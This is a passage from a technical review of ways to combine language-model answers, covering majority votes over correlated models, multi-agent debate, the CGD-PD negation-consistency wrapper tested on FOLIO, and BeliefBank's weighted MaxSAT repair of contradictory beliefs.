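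There is better evidence that running a program helps by more than adding computation. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, executed programs corrected far more wrong votes than the same number of further reasoning attempts. A program's output provides new information, whereas a model rereading its own answer can repeat the original mistake.

It is still unclear how much revision helps with proofs. Nomos succeeds without it, which suggests that strict selection may account for much of the gain. A direct test would give two wrappers the same token budget and the same five-pass verifier. One would revise each rejected proof using the bug report, and the other would discard it and write a new one. If the second wrapper solved as many problems, the bug reports would have added nothing beyond the rejection itself.

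## Pooling different models and letting them debate

A model that checks its own work often misses a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. A different model, trained by another company, might not have the same weakness. Two kinds of wrapper are based on this idea. A pool puts the same question to several models and usually takes a vote. In a debate, the models, or several copies of one model, read each other's answers and revise their own before the vote. Neither can correct much unless the voters make different mistakes.

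### How correlation limits a vote

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote, so random errors fade as votes accumulate. If every two votes have correlation r, the variance is instead

σ² × (1 + r(n − 1)) / n.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

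effective votes = n / (1 + r(n − 1)).

For ten voters at r = 0.3, this is 10 / (1 + 0.3 × 9) = 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Dividing the top and bottom by n turns the formula into 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). The term (1 − r)/n is never negative, so the result can't exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here, no matter how many voters are added.

| Correlation r | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
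| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) measured the correlation between repeated answers from the same model, using five open models and four benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.80, so an unlimited number of votes from one of these models is equivalent to between 1.25 and 2.9 independent votes. The correlations are high because a model tends to answer a given question correctly every time or incorrectly every time.

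The effective number measures how much random variation a vote removes, which helps only if the right answer is the most likely one.

Adding other models helps if their errors are less correlated with the first model's than its own replies are with each other. For k models with n/k votes each, Nguyen and colleagues give the effective number as

n / (1 + v(n/k − 1) + b(n − n/k)),

where v is the correlation between two replies from one model and b the correlation between replies from different models. Suppose v is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Nine votes from one model are then worth 1.55 independent votes, and three votes from each of three models are worth 1.96.

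### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two multiple-choice leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

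Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for other observable features. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

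Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exams contain tempting wrong options and sometimes faulty answer keys. Faulty keys could explain part of the link with accuracy, because they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. But if most models choose the same tempting wrong option, it will win the vote regardless of how similar the models are.

Shared errors also make a second model a less reliable verifier. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

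### When a vote loses to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, about ten points above the average model. However, four models did better alone, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

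For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to recover them. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 blind guesses per question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

They attribute the vote's deficit to correlated errors, but unequal ability probably contributed too, because every model had one vote, including two that scored below 0.6. Suppose the best of three models is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote improves on the best model's answer when that model is wrong and both others are right, which happens 0.1 × 0.7² = 4.9% of the time. It can replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the best model is right and both others are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.3² = 8.1%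 of the time. The vote is then up to 3.2 points less accurate than the best model, even without correlated errors. In this example, the weaker two must each be right more than 75% of the time before the vote is sure to help.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs).

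| Benchmark | Trios | Trios whose vote beat their best member | Average change from the best member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every trio, the best member missed at least one question that another member got right, so pooling could have improved on the best member's score. But the best member was the only one right 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as it was the only one wrong.

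Some choices in the audit make pooling look worse than it needs to. Many trios combine a strong model with two much weaker ones, which a user could avoid. A three-way split counted as a wrong vote, although a wrapper could fall back on its best member's answer. Kim also picked the best member using the same questions on which the vote was scored. Choosing the best member on half the questions and scoring on the other half raised the success rates to 16%, 13% and 3%.

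Picking models for their diversity is also risky. One simple diversity score is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Across the trios, this score had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" trio would mostly mean choosing the weakest.

A better approach is to pool strong models from different families. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested 12 models on true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions in the MedMCQA benchmark. It modelled each model's performance on a statement as a hidden score, with an error occurring whenever the score fell below a threshold. These scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

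They also derived the lowest error rate that an unlimited pool could reach. If every model has accuracy α and every two hidden scores have correlation ρ, the floor is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and the average measured correlation of 0.55, the floor is 12.8%. No way of combining the answers could do better, however many such models joined the pool.

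Pooling the five most accurate models, mostly from OpenAI, gave an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as GPT-5-chat alone. A pool of five strong models from four companies, chosen for the new information each added, reached 16.3%. The more varied pool was therefore slightly more accurate with the same number of calls, but choosing the models and learning how to combine them took thousands of statements with known answers. A selection rule that put more weight on avoiding overlap picked much weaker models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

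### A debate, round by round

In the usual protocol, each participant is called an agent. The agents can be copies of one model or different models. With three agents and three rounds, a debate runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each agent receives the other two answers, including their reasoning, and either keeps or changes its own.
3. The agents read the second-round answers and reply once more.
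4. A program takes a vote over the three final answers.

This takes nine calls, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made that comparison for 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using 100 questions per test. The table gives average percentage accuracy for debates among copies of one model. MMLU is a set of academic questions with four options each.

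| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three tests. It had no clear advantage over nine independent answers on any test, and on CommonSenseQA it was 2.3 points worse. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents read each other's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long.

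The exchange helped somewhat, as agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed level through the fifth. Using the same number of calls to collect independent answers worked at least as well.

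Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make copies of one model differ. Spreading their temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 made no measurable difference to a vote. Giving the copies personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy. The most similar personas lowered it most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonSenseQA compared with a debate without personas. The most varied personas lowered it less, so variety did not cause the drop. Small models seem to answer less well when they also have to play a role.

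A technical fault can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript grows each round, and if it fills the context window (the maximum text a model can handle at once), the agents have no room to reply. Scoring programs then count the empty replies as wrong. In seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of final replies were empty on three tests. Across all models, debate first appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. After Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points.

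Copies also tend to follow the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics and science questions, running three-round debates among ten copies of each. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy reconsider its own answer without seeing the others, and its accuracy was equal or lower. In the most extreme setting, copies adopted the majority answer 85.5% of the time, and even copies that saw only two others conformed heavily. Following a majority is sensible when its members are independent, but nine matching answers from copies of one model can be weaker evidence than three independent answers, although the prompt presents all nine as separate answers.

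### Reading uses up room for reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for debate's poor results under tight limits. They assume that each agent has one fixed window for everything it reads and writes. With n agents, the room left for reasoning is

window − question − overhead − (n − 1) × length of one message.

To see what the lost room costs, they capped a single agent's reply at different lengths and measured its accuracy. Accuracy stayed near zero until the cap approached the length of a normal solution, then rose steeply and levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the fitted curve is

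accuracy = 87.4% × g^6.9 / (g^6.9 + 256^6.9),

where g is the number of tokens left for reasoning. At 256 tokens, close to the model's median solution length of 264, accuracy is half its maximum. The table applies this curve to a window of 1,200 tokens, with the study's values of 128 tokens for the question, 64 for overhead and 320 for each message.

| Agents | Tokens left for reasoning | Predicted accuracy of each agent |
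| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,008 | 87% |
| 2 | 688 | 87% |
| 3 | 368 | 81% |
| 4 | 64 (the minimum allowed) | about 0% |

The third agent adds a vote but makes all three less accurate, and the fourth leaves too few tokens for any of them to finish a solution. In a vote without debate, every copy keeps the full 1,008 tokens.

The main experiment compared voting and debate at 980 settings, covering every combination of five models, four benchmarks, seven window sizes and seven group sizes. Voting matched or beat debate at 93% of them, although debate made twice as many calls because each agent answered and then revised its answer. Voting was significantly better at 57% of the settings and debate at 0.5%, and the rest showed no clear difference.

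The gap depended on the window. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points on average, but this includes groups so large that each agent got only the minimum of 64 tokens. Without those cases, the lead was 13.7 points. In another test, with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was under one point at every window from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens and never exceeded the variation between runs.

When agents have plenty of room to write, debate should win if reading another answer makes them more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving each agent 2,048 tokens for its response and either one other answer to read or none. Reading another answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, but raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1 points, respectively. Debate therefore collapses in small windows because agents lack room, but removing the limit does not ensure that debate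 helps.

The models in this study had at most 12 billion parameters and usually needed only a few hundred tokens per solution. Many interfaces now allow far more than 1,200 tokens, so the largest gaps are a poor guide to typical use. Models that write long chains of reasoning could still run out of tokens, as the empty replies in Ferreira and colleagues' tests show. If each agent has a separate limit for output tokens, the text it reads no longer reduces the number left for reasoning, although the user still pays for the input tokens.

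### Where debate or a mixed pool does better

Teams of different models overturn wrong majorities more often than copies of one model do. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, they overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for the copies. This is an advantage over the first round, but collecting more independent answers can also overturn an early majority, and the figures leave out right majorities that became wrong.

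Debate scored 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for nine votes from the same three models. The deficit of 1.04 points (interval 0.52 to 1.61) was about the same on a second set of questions. Teams of four models with five agents did as well as a matched vote. One arrangement of these larger teams beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU, but this was the only significant win among 20 combinations of team type and test, so it could be due to chance.

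Mixing small models was sometimes very useful even without a debate. Ferreira and colleagues found 19 combinations of team and test, all on knowledge questions, where debate raised a weak or middling team at least ten points above its best member's single answer. Even in these cases, selected for debate's success, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote over the same models. A typical pool would gain less, because these are debate's best results, and both gains compare nine calls with one. As with the helper models that overrode another model's vote, much of the benefit came from which models took part.

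*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared debate with a vote over three answers, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens. In the debate, two agents answered, rebutted each other and made closing statements, and then a moderator gave a verdict. Debate was the best method in one of four pairings of model and benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. Despite the shared limit, a typical debate on MuSiQue used more than 400 tokens, while a typical vote used between 26 and 117. On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Debate may have done worse there partly because it allowed only 192 tokens for each first answer, while the vote allowed 320.

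In the pairing that debate won, its advantage came from questions on which all three votes differed, where it corrected 16 wrong answers and spoiled 2 right ones. On the other questions it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. A wrapper that held a debate only after a three-way split scored 45.0%, and the same rule raised the other model, Ministral 3 8B, from 49.0% to 50.7%. Neither gain over the best single method was statistically significant. The rule also misses 31 of the 47 corrections, which came after at least two votes had agreed on a wrong answer. The paper's abstract says that 66% of the corrections followed unanimous votes, but that figure is correct only if two-to-one splits are included. The paper's own counts give 17 of 47, or 36%.

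The most favourable results for debate come from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested 34 configurations of voting, self-revision, debate and mixture-of-agents on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer in parallel and a model then combines their answers into one. With equal computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Voting stopped improving earlier, while the other two methods kept gaining, especially on harder tasks.

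Nguyen and colleagues point out that these agents had separate contexts, so reading each other's answers did not reduce their room to reason. That loss of room was the main handicap in Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments. Separate contexts can't fully explain the disagreement with Ferreira and colleagues, who found no advantage for debate even after they enlarged the context window. Harder tasks and larger budgets may explain some of the rest. Mixture-of-agents was most efficient when it used more parallel answers than rounds of combining them, which fits the finding that most of debate's benefit comes from the first exchange.

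## Checking a statement against its negation: a worked case

Votes and debates ask models the same question several times, so a model that is consistently wrong tends to repeat its mistake. A wrapper can also ask a different question whose answer is logically tied to the first. If a model accepts both a claim and its negation, one of the two answers is wrong, and the wrapper can detect the error without identifying which answer it is in.

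Logical consistency requires that a model's answers to related questions not contradict each other. The simplest case involves a statement and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

### True, False and Unknown

Many logic benchmarks allow a third answer. The model receives a set of premises S and a hypothesis H. The premises entail H if H holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. The right answer is then

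- True if S entails H,
- False if S entails not-H,
- Unknown if S entails neither.

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 487 short stories. It gives each story in both English and first-order logic, a notation with exact symbols for words such as "all", "some", "or" and "not". In one story, which lists the six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True by elimination, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because the story has no information about Joey. Joey either is a wild turkey or isn't, and Unknown means only that the premises don't settle which.

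Negating the hypothesis swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged, because H and not-H trade places in the definitions. In another FOLIO story, the premises don't settle whether James has lunch at the company, so "James has lunch in the company" and "James does not have lunch in the company" are both Unknown. The rule assumes that the premises don't contradict each other, because contradictory premises entail every statement and its negation.

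Two three-way answers can combine in nine ways, and only three of them obey the rule: True with False, False with True, and Unknown with Unknown. An Unknown is genuine if the premises leave the statement open, and needless if they settle it. The literature calls a needless Unknown an epistemic Unknown. If a model returns a needless Unknown for both a statement and its negation, the rule can't detect the two mistakes because the answers are consistent.

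A model may answer Unknown needlessly because it misses a chain of reasoning, reacts to the wording, or has low confidence in its reasoning. Needless Unknowns can also arise when a program does the reasoning. In *LINC*, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), a model translated FOLIO's English into formulas and a theorem prover drew the conclusions. One translation turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not conclude that the man was German and returned Unknown. With GPT-4 as the translator, the system returned Unknown on 57% of the examples, compared with 41% when GPT-4 reasoned in English.

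### The steps of CGD-PD

In *Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe CGD-PD, a wrapper that uses the negation rule and also tries to remove needless Unknowns. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who tested self-correction.) CGD-PD needs no training, token probabilities or solver. The model's replies are all short structured answers with no written reasoning.

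The experiments used FOLIO's formulas instead of its English because negating a formula is mechanical. The wrapper puts "NOT:" in front of the formula, and the prompt includes an instruction to negate everything that follows. Negating English is less reliable. For example, "All the guests did not leave" can mean that nobody left, or only that somebody stayed.

In the steps below, a definite answer is True or False.

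1. The wrapper asks the model to classify H, and in a separate call to classify not-H. If one answer is True and the other False, it returns the answer for H.
2. If either answer is Unknown, the wrapper asks that question again. The new prompt mentions the earlier Unknown and repeats the definitions. A model that stays with Unknown must name the fact it would need to decide.
3. If exactly one of the two answers is now definite, the wrapper uses the negation rule to turn it into an answer for H. For example, True for not-H becomes False for H. The paper calls this projection.
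4. If both answers are still Unknown, the wrapper asks two yes-or-no questions: whether the premises entail H, and whether they entail not-H. Yes followed by no gives True, and no followed by yes gives False. Two noes give Unknown, and so do two yeses, since they contradict each other.
5. If both answers are definite, the wrapper makes an adjudicating call. The same model sees the premises, the hypothesis and both earlier answers, and chooses the final answer. This step is meant for contradictions, such as True for both H and not-H.

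The number of calls depends on the path.

| First two answers | After asking again | What decides the answer | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One True, one False | Not needed | The answer for H | 2 |
| Both True or both False | Not needed | Adjudicator | 3 |
| One definite, one Unknown | Still Unknown | Negation rule | 3 |
| One definite, one Unknown | Now definite | Adjudicator | 4 |
| Both Unknown | One becomes definite | Negation rule | 4 |
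| Both Unknown | Both become definite | Adjudicator | 5 |
| Both Unknown | Both still Unknown | Two yes-or-no questions | 6 |

The table follows the published algorithm, which makes an unnecessary call to the adjudicator if asking again produces two definite answers that obey the rule.

The prompts also require less than the description of the method says. Huang and colleagues say step 2 requires a quoted premise to support any definite answer, to discourage guesses. The prompt they published requires a quotation only when the answer stays Unknown, and the model is instructed to leave that field empty for True or False. The yes-or-no questions, which they call proof-driven, don't require a proof either.

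### One story, two statements

Two of GPT-5.2's cases in the paper share the premise that the Picuris Mountains are a range in New Mexico or Texas. In the first, H is "The Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico", which the benchmark labels False. The baseline, a single call, returned True. The wrapper's first call returned Unknown for H, and its second returned True for not-H. The third call, which asked about H again, evidently didn't produce a definite answer, so the wrapper applied the negation rule and turned True for not-H into False for H, correcting the baseline's answer.

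In the second case, H is "The Picuris Mountains are in Texas", and its label is Unknown. The single call returned False. The wrapper got Unknown for both H and not-H, and got the same answers when it repeated both queries. It then got "no" to both yes-or-no questions and returned Unknown, after six calls in total.

In both cases the baseline and the wrapper's first call used the same prompt but gave different answers. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to prevent this, but Sun found that the GPT-5.2 endpoint rejected any temperature setting, and a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. For the Texas statement, the second attempt at the original question was already right and the other five calls changed nothing, so the correction came from rerunning the classifier and not from logic. On average, a rerun should spoil about as many answers as it fixes, so it probably can't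 explain the whole gain. Using the wrapper's first call as the baseline would have removed the doubt about how much it explains.

The two labels also seem inconsistent. If the mountains are in New Mexico or Texas, and the premises rule out New Mexico, the premises entail Texas, so the second label should be True. Assuming both statements come from one story, either a label is wrong or the formulas don't match the English. The wrapper's answers matched both labels, and each answer passed its own negation check.

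### Results on 204 examples

Huang and colleagues tested two models on the 204 validation examples in FOLIO's first release. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 63.7% with one call to 68.1% with the wrapper, which averaged 4.36 calls per example. The gain was 4.4 points (95% interval: 1.5 to 7.4). Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 49.0% with an average of 4.91 calls, a gain of 6.9 points (interval: 3.4 to 10.3).

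GPT-5.2 went from 130 right answers to 139, a net gain of 9, and Claude went from 86 to 100, a net gain of 14. GPT-5.2 needed about 685 extra calls, or 76 per answer gained, and Claude needed about 798, or 57 per answer gained. Claude gained more mostly because it had more errors to correct. Each model's net gain was about 12% of the errors it made with one call.

The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many examples are in each group. The premises prove or disprove 135 of the 204 statements, and the other 69 can't be determined from them.

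| Outcome | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, wrapper | Claude, one call | Claude, wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right True or False | 69 | 78 | 30 | 52 |
| Genuine Unknown | 61 | 61 | 56 | 48 |
| Needless Unknown | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| Wrong True or False, settled statement | 10 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Wrong True or False, open statement | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

With the wrapper, GPT-5.2 improved or stayed the same on every row. It gave 7 fewer needless Unknowns, and its wrong definite answers fell from 18 to 16. Claude's wrong definite answers rose from 20 to 32, mostly because it gave definite answers to 21 statements whose correct answer was Unknown, up from 13. Its accuracy improved only because it gained more right answers than it lost by changing correct Unknowns to definite answers.

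Whether that helps a user depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a needless Unknown earns nothing, and a wrong True or False loses c points. The wrapper then changes Claude's total by 14 − 12c, which is negative once c exceeds about 1.2. It changes GPT-5.2's total by 9 + 2c, which is positive for any penalty c.

The wrapper changed 34 of Claude's answers, and the number of Unknowns fell by exactly 34, from 154 to 120, so every override must have turned an Unknown into True or False. Of the 34, 22 were rescues, 8 were regressions on open statements, and 4 replaced a needless Unknown with the wrong verdict. Although the wrapper's design centres on contradictions, none of the gain came from correcting a wrong True or False from Claude's single call.

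GPT-5.2 had 15 overrides. With a net gain of 9, these can include at most three regressions.

The formula for paired comparisons, applied to 22 rescues and 8 regressions, gives an interval of about 1.7 to 12.0 points for Claude's gain. This is noticeably wider than the published interval, which is about as wide as 14 rescues and no regressions would produce. The corrected interval still excludes zero. GPT-5.2's interval also excludes zero, even with the full three regressions, which would make it about 0.7 to 8.1 points.

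### Why the Unknowns fell

When one call returns a definite answer and the other returns Unknown, projection always keeps the definite answer. This helps on settled statements, because the model has two chances to find the answer. But on open statements, a mistaken True or False from one call overrides a correct Unknown from the other.

Claude's single call wrongly gave a definite answer to 13 of the 69 open statements, or 19%. If its answer for not-H were independent and equally error-prone, at least one of the two answers would be definite 34% of the time. With the wrapper, Claude's actual rate was 30%. GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 12%, so the wrapper doesn't always add these errors, but nothing in the projection step prevents them.

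The wrapper was only moderately good at telling the two kinds of Unknown apart. It replaced 26 of Claude's 98 needless Unknowns (27%) and 8 of the 56 genuine ones (14%) with a definite answer. It was better at choosing the correct answer, and got 22 of those 26 right.

The yes-or-no questions contributed very little. The wrapper used all six calls on 54% of GPT-5.2's examples and 61% of Claude's, although the paper describes two calls as the common case. Only examples that reach the yes-or-no questions use six calls, and almost as many examples ended as Unknown: 53.9% for GPT-5.2 and 58.8% for Claude. If the adjudicator always chose True or False, as the paper describes, the two questions produced a definite answer for at most one GPT-5.2 example and about five Claude examples. These questions accounted for nearly a third of all the extra calls. Stopping after four calls and returning Unknown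 would have given almost the same answers.

The remaining possible sources of the gain are asking again, projection and adjudication, and the results don't separate them. A useful control would be to ask about H again after an Unknown, without mentioning not-H. If that produced as large a gain, the negation rule would be adding little beyond the effect of asking twice.

### Earlier versions that used three calls

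While developing the method, Huang and colleagues tried two cheaper designs that each made three calls per example. gate3 spread its calls over related prompts and combined the replies in a simple step. CGR3 also asked about logically related statements, but took their logical relation into account when combining the answers. Neither used the yes-or-no questions. The table gives GPT-5.2's results on 500 training examples.

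| Method | Calls | Accuracy | Answers that were Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call | 1 | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| gate3 | 3 | 63.2% | 56.8% |
| CGR3 | 3 | 65.4% | 45.4% |
| CGD-PD | 3.85 | 68.2% | 39.6% |

The first variant tripled the cost, gained nothing and returned slightly more Unknowns. The second made the same number of calls and gained 2.2 points, so the way a wrapper combines answers matters. Huang and colleagues report that CGR3's gains were sensitive to how it resolved contradictions and doubt. They also tried penalising Unknown answers in the prompt, but this didn't reliably reduce them and sometimes led the model to give verdicts on open statements.

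With CGD-PD, GPT-5.2 gained a net 25 right answers (5.0 points) on the training set and returned 74 fewer Unknowns. On the validation set, it gained a net 9 right answers (4.4 points) but returned only 7 fewer Unknowns. The wrapper seems to have produced similar accuracy gains in different ways. The training result is weaker evidence because Huang and colleagues used that set while choosing the design.

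### Comparisons the experiment lacks

The baseline made one call per example, and the wrapper made between four and five. There was no comparison with a majority vote over the same number of repeated baseline calls (self-consistency). That comparison would show whether asking related questions improves accuracy more than repeating the original one, which is the main claim for a method like this. Voting might not have helped much, because Claude returned Unknown on three quarters of the examples, and if Unknown is its most likely answer to a question, more votes will only confirm it.

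Written reasoning is probably the more important omission. Schoelkopf and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 64.2% on the English version of FOLIO when it gave only an answer, 68.9% when it reasoned step by step in one call, and 69.5% when a vote was added. One call with reasoning therefore gave GPT-4 about as large a gain as the whole wrapper gave GPT-5.2, though GPT-4 must have written many more tokens. Olausson and colleagues report 75.3% for GPT-4 with reasoning and ten votes, on the 182 validation examples left after they removed faulty ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 68.1% because the input and prompts differ, but they suggest that forbidding written reasoning made the baseline weak. Claude's 42.2% is only eight points above the 33.8% a program would score by always answering Unknown.

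Another difficulty with using formulas is that a theorem prover can work on them directly, with no model calls. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, ran one on FOLIO's original validation formulas, and its verdicts differed from the published labels 18% of the time. Measured against those labels, the prover would score about 82%, well above either model with the wrapper. The wrapper would be more useful on English text, which a prover can't use without a translation, but the negation is harder to write in English and the measured gains may not hold.

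Brunello and colleagues attribute most of the prover's 18% disagreement to faulty formulas in the benchmark, and they corrected 17 of the labels. Olausson and colleagues had already found errors in 22 of the 204 examples that CGD-PD was later tested on. Both 17 and 22 are larger than the net gains of 9 and 14.

Some of these faults would make a correct answer of Unknown look needless. *FOLIO validation curated*, a corrected copy of the data, includes a story in which Roderick Strong leads a wrestling team. His name is "roderickStrong" in the original premises but "roderickstrong" in the conclusion. In formal logic these are two different people, so the premises don't settle whether the second one leads a team, and the prover returns Unknown although the label is True. In another story, every piece of music has a composer who wrote it, and Beethoven wrote a symphony. The label for "Beethoven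 is a composer" was changed from True to Unknown because the premises don't include a rule that only composers write music.

The prompts tell the model to be literal, so a model that follows them should answer Unknown in both cases and lose a point for each. A wrapper that pushed it to True would be credited with two rescues. The corrected copy comes from a later release than the one Huang and colleagues used, so it is uncertain how many of their rescues depend on such faults. Rescoring the saved answers against labels from a prover would settle the number without new model calls.

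## Enforcing many logical constraints at once

CGD-PD compares only two answers, so when they conflict it has to ask the model again. Other wrappers ask about a network of related statements and can use the other answers to help resolve a conflict.

### Finding the cheapest repair

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a wrapper of this kind around Macaw, a question-answering model whose weights stayed fixed. Macaw judges simple statements about animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. Rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" connect the statements, and each rule has a weight. The wrapper looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the lowest total penalty:

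total penalty = confidence of every answer it flips + weight of every rule still broken.

Computer scientists call this weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. Unlike the satisfiability problems described earlier, it allows the solver to violate clauses for a penalty. The solver is a conventional program and makes no model calls.

One of Macaw's real errors was accepting that a pine is a vertebrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model accepts "a pine is a plant" (confidence 0.7), "a pine is a vertebrate" (0.8) and "a pine is a tree" (0.9). Two rules apply, each with a weight of 1.0: trees are plants, and nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate.

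| Answers flipped to false | Confidence overridden | Rules still broken | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plant | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Plant and tree | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The remaining four combinations have penalties of at least 1.7, so the solver correctly rejects "vertebrate". The statement about trees raises the penalty for rejecting "plant". Without it, the solver would have rejected "plant" instead, at a penalty of 0.7, because the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one.

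The same arithmetic can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver changed the answer to true. Suppose the model rejects that statement with confidence 0.6, and accepts that rats catch mice (0.8) and have tails (0.9). Under two weak rules, an animal that catches mice is probably a cat (weight 0.4), and so is an animal with a tail (0.3). Keeping all three answers breaks both rules, for a total penalty of 0.7. Changing the answer about mice gives a penalty of 1.1, and changing the one about tails gives 1.3. Accepting that a rat is a cat satisfies both rules with a penalty of only 0.6, so the solver makes that change and introduces an error. Neither rule could have overturned the answer alone, but the solver adds their weights as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

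The solver corrected far more verdicts than it made wrong. Kassner and colleagues tested 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. The solver raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that hold, from 72.5% to 96.0%. F1, which combines the share of "true" verdicts that are right with the share of true statements the system finds, rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. On its own, Macaw labeled far too many statements true. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and one of the false ones was "a poodle is a bathroom". Rules that state which categories exclude each other are well suited to removing errors of that kind.

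Two features of the test favoured the solver. The rules contained knowledge from outside the model, because the researchers took them from existing databases and checked many by hand. The researchers also labelled only some of the statements themselves and used the same rules to derive the other labels, so answers that obey the rules tend to match the answer key. The method isn't strictly training-free, since the researchers chose the rule weights using 1,072 labelled facts and tuned a factor that scales the model's confidence.

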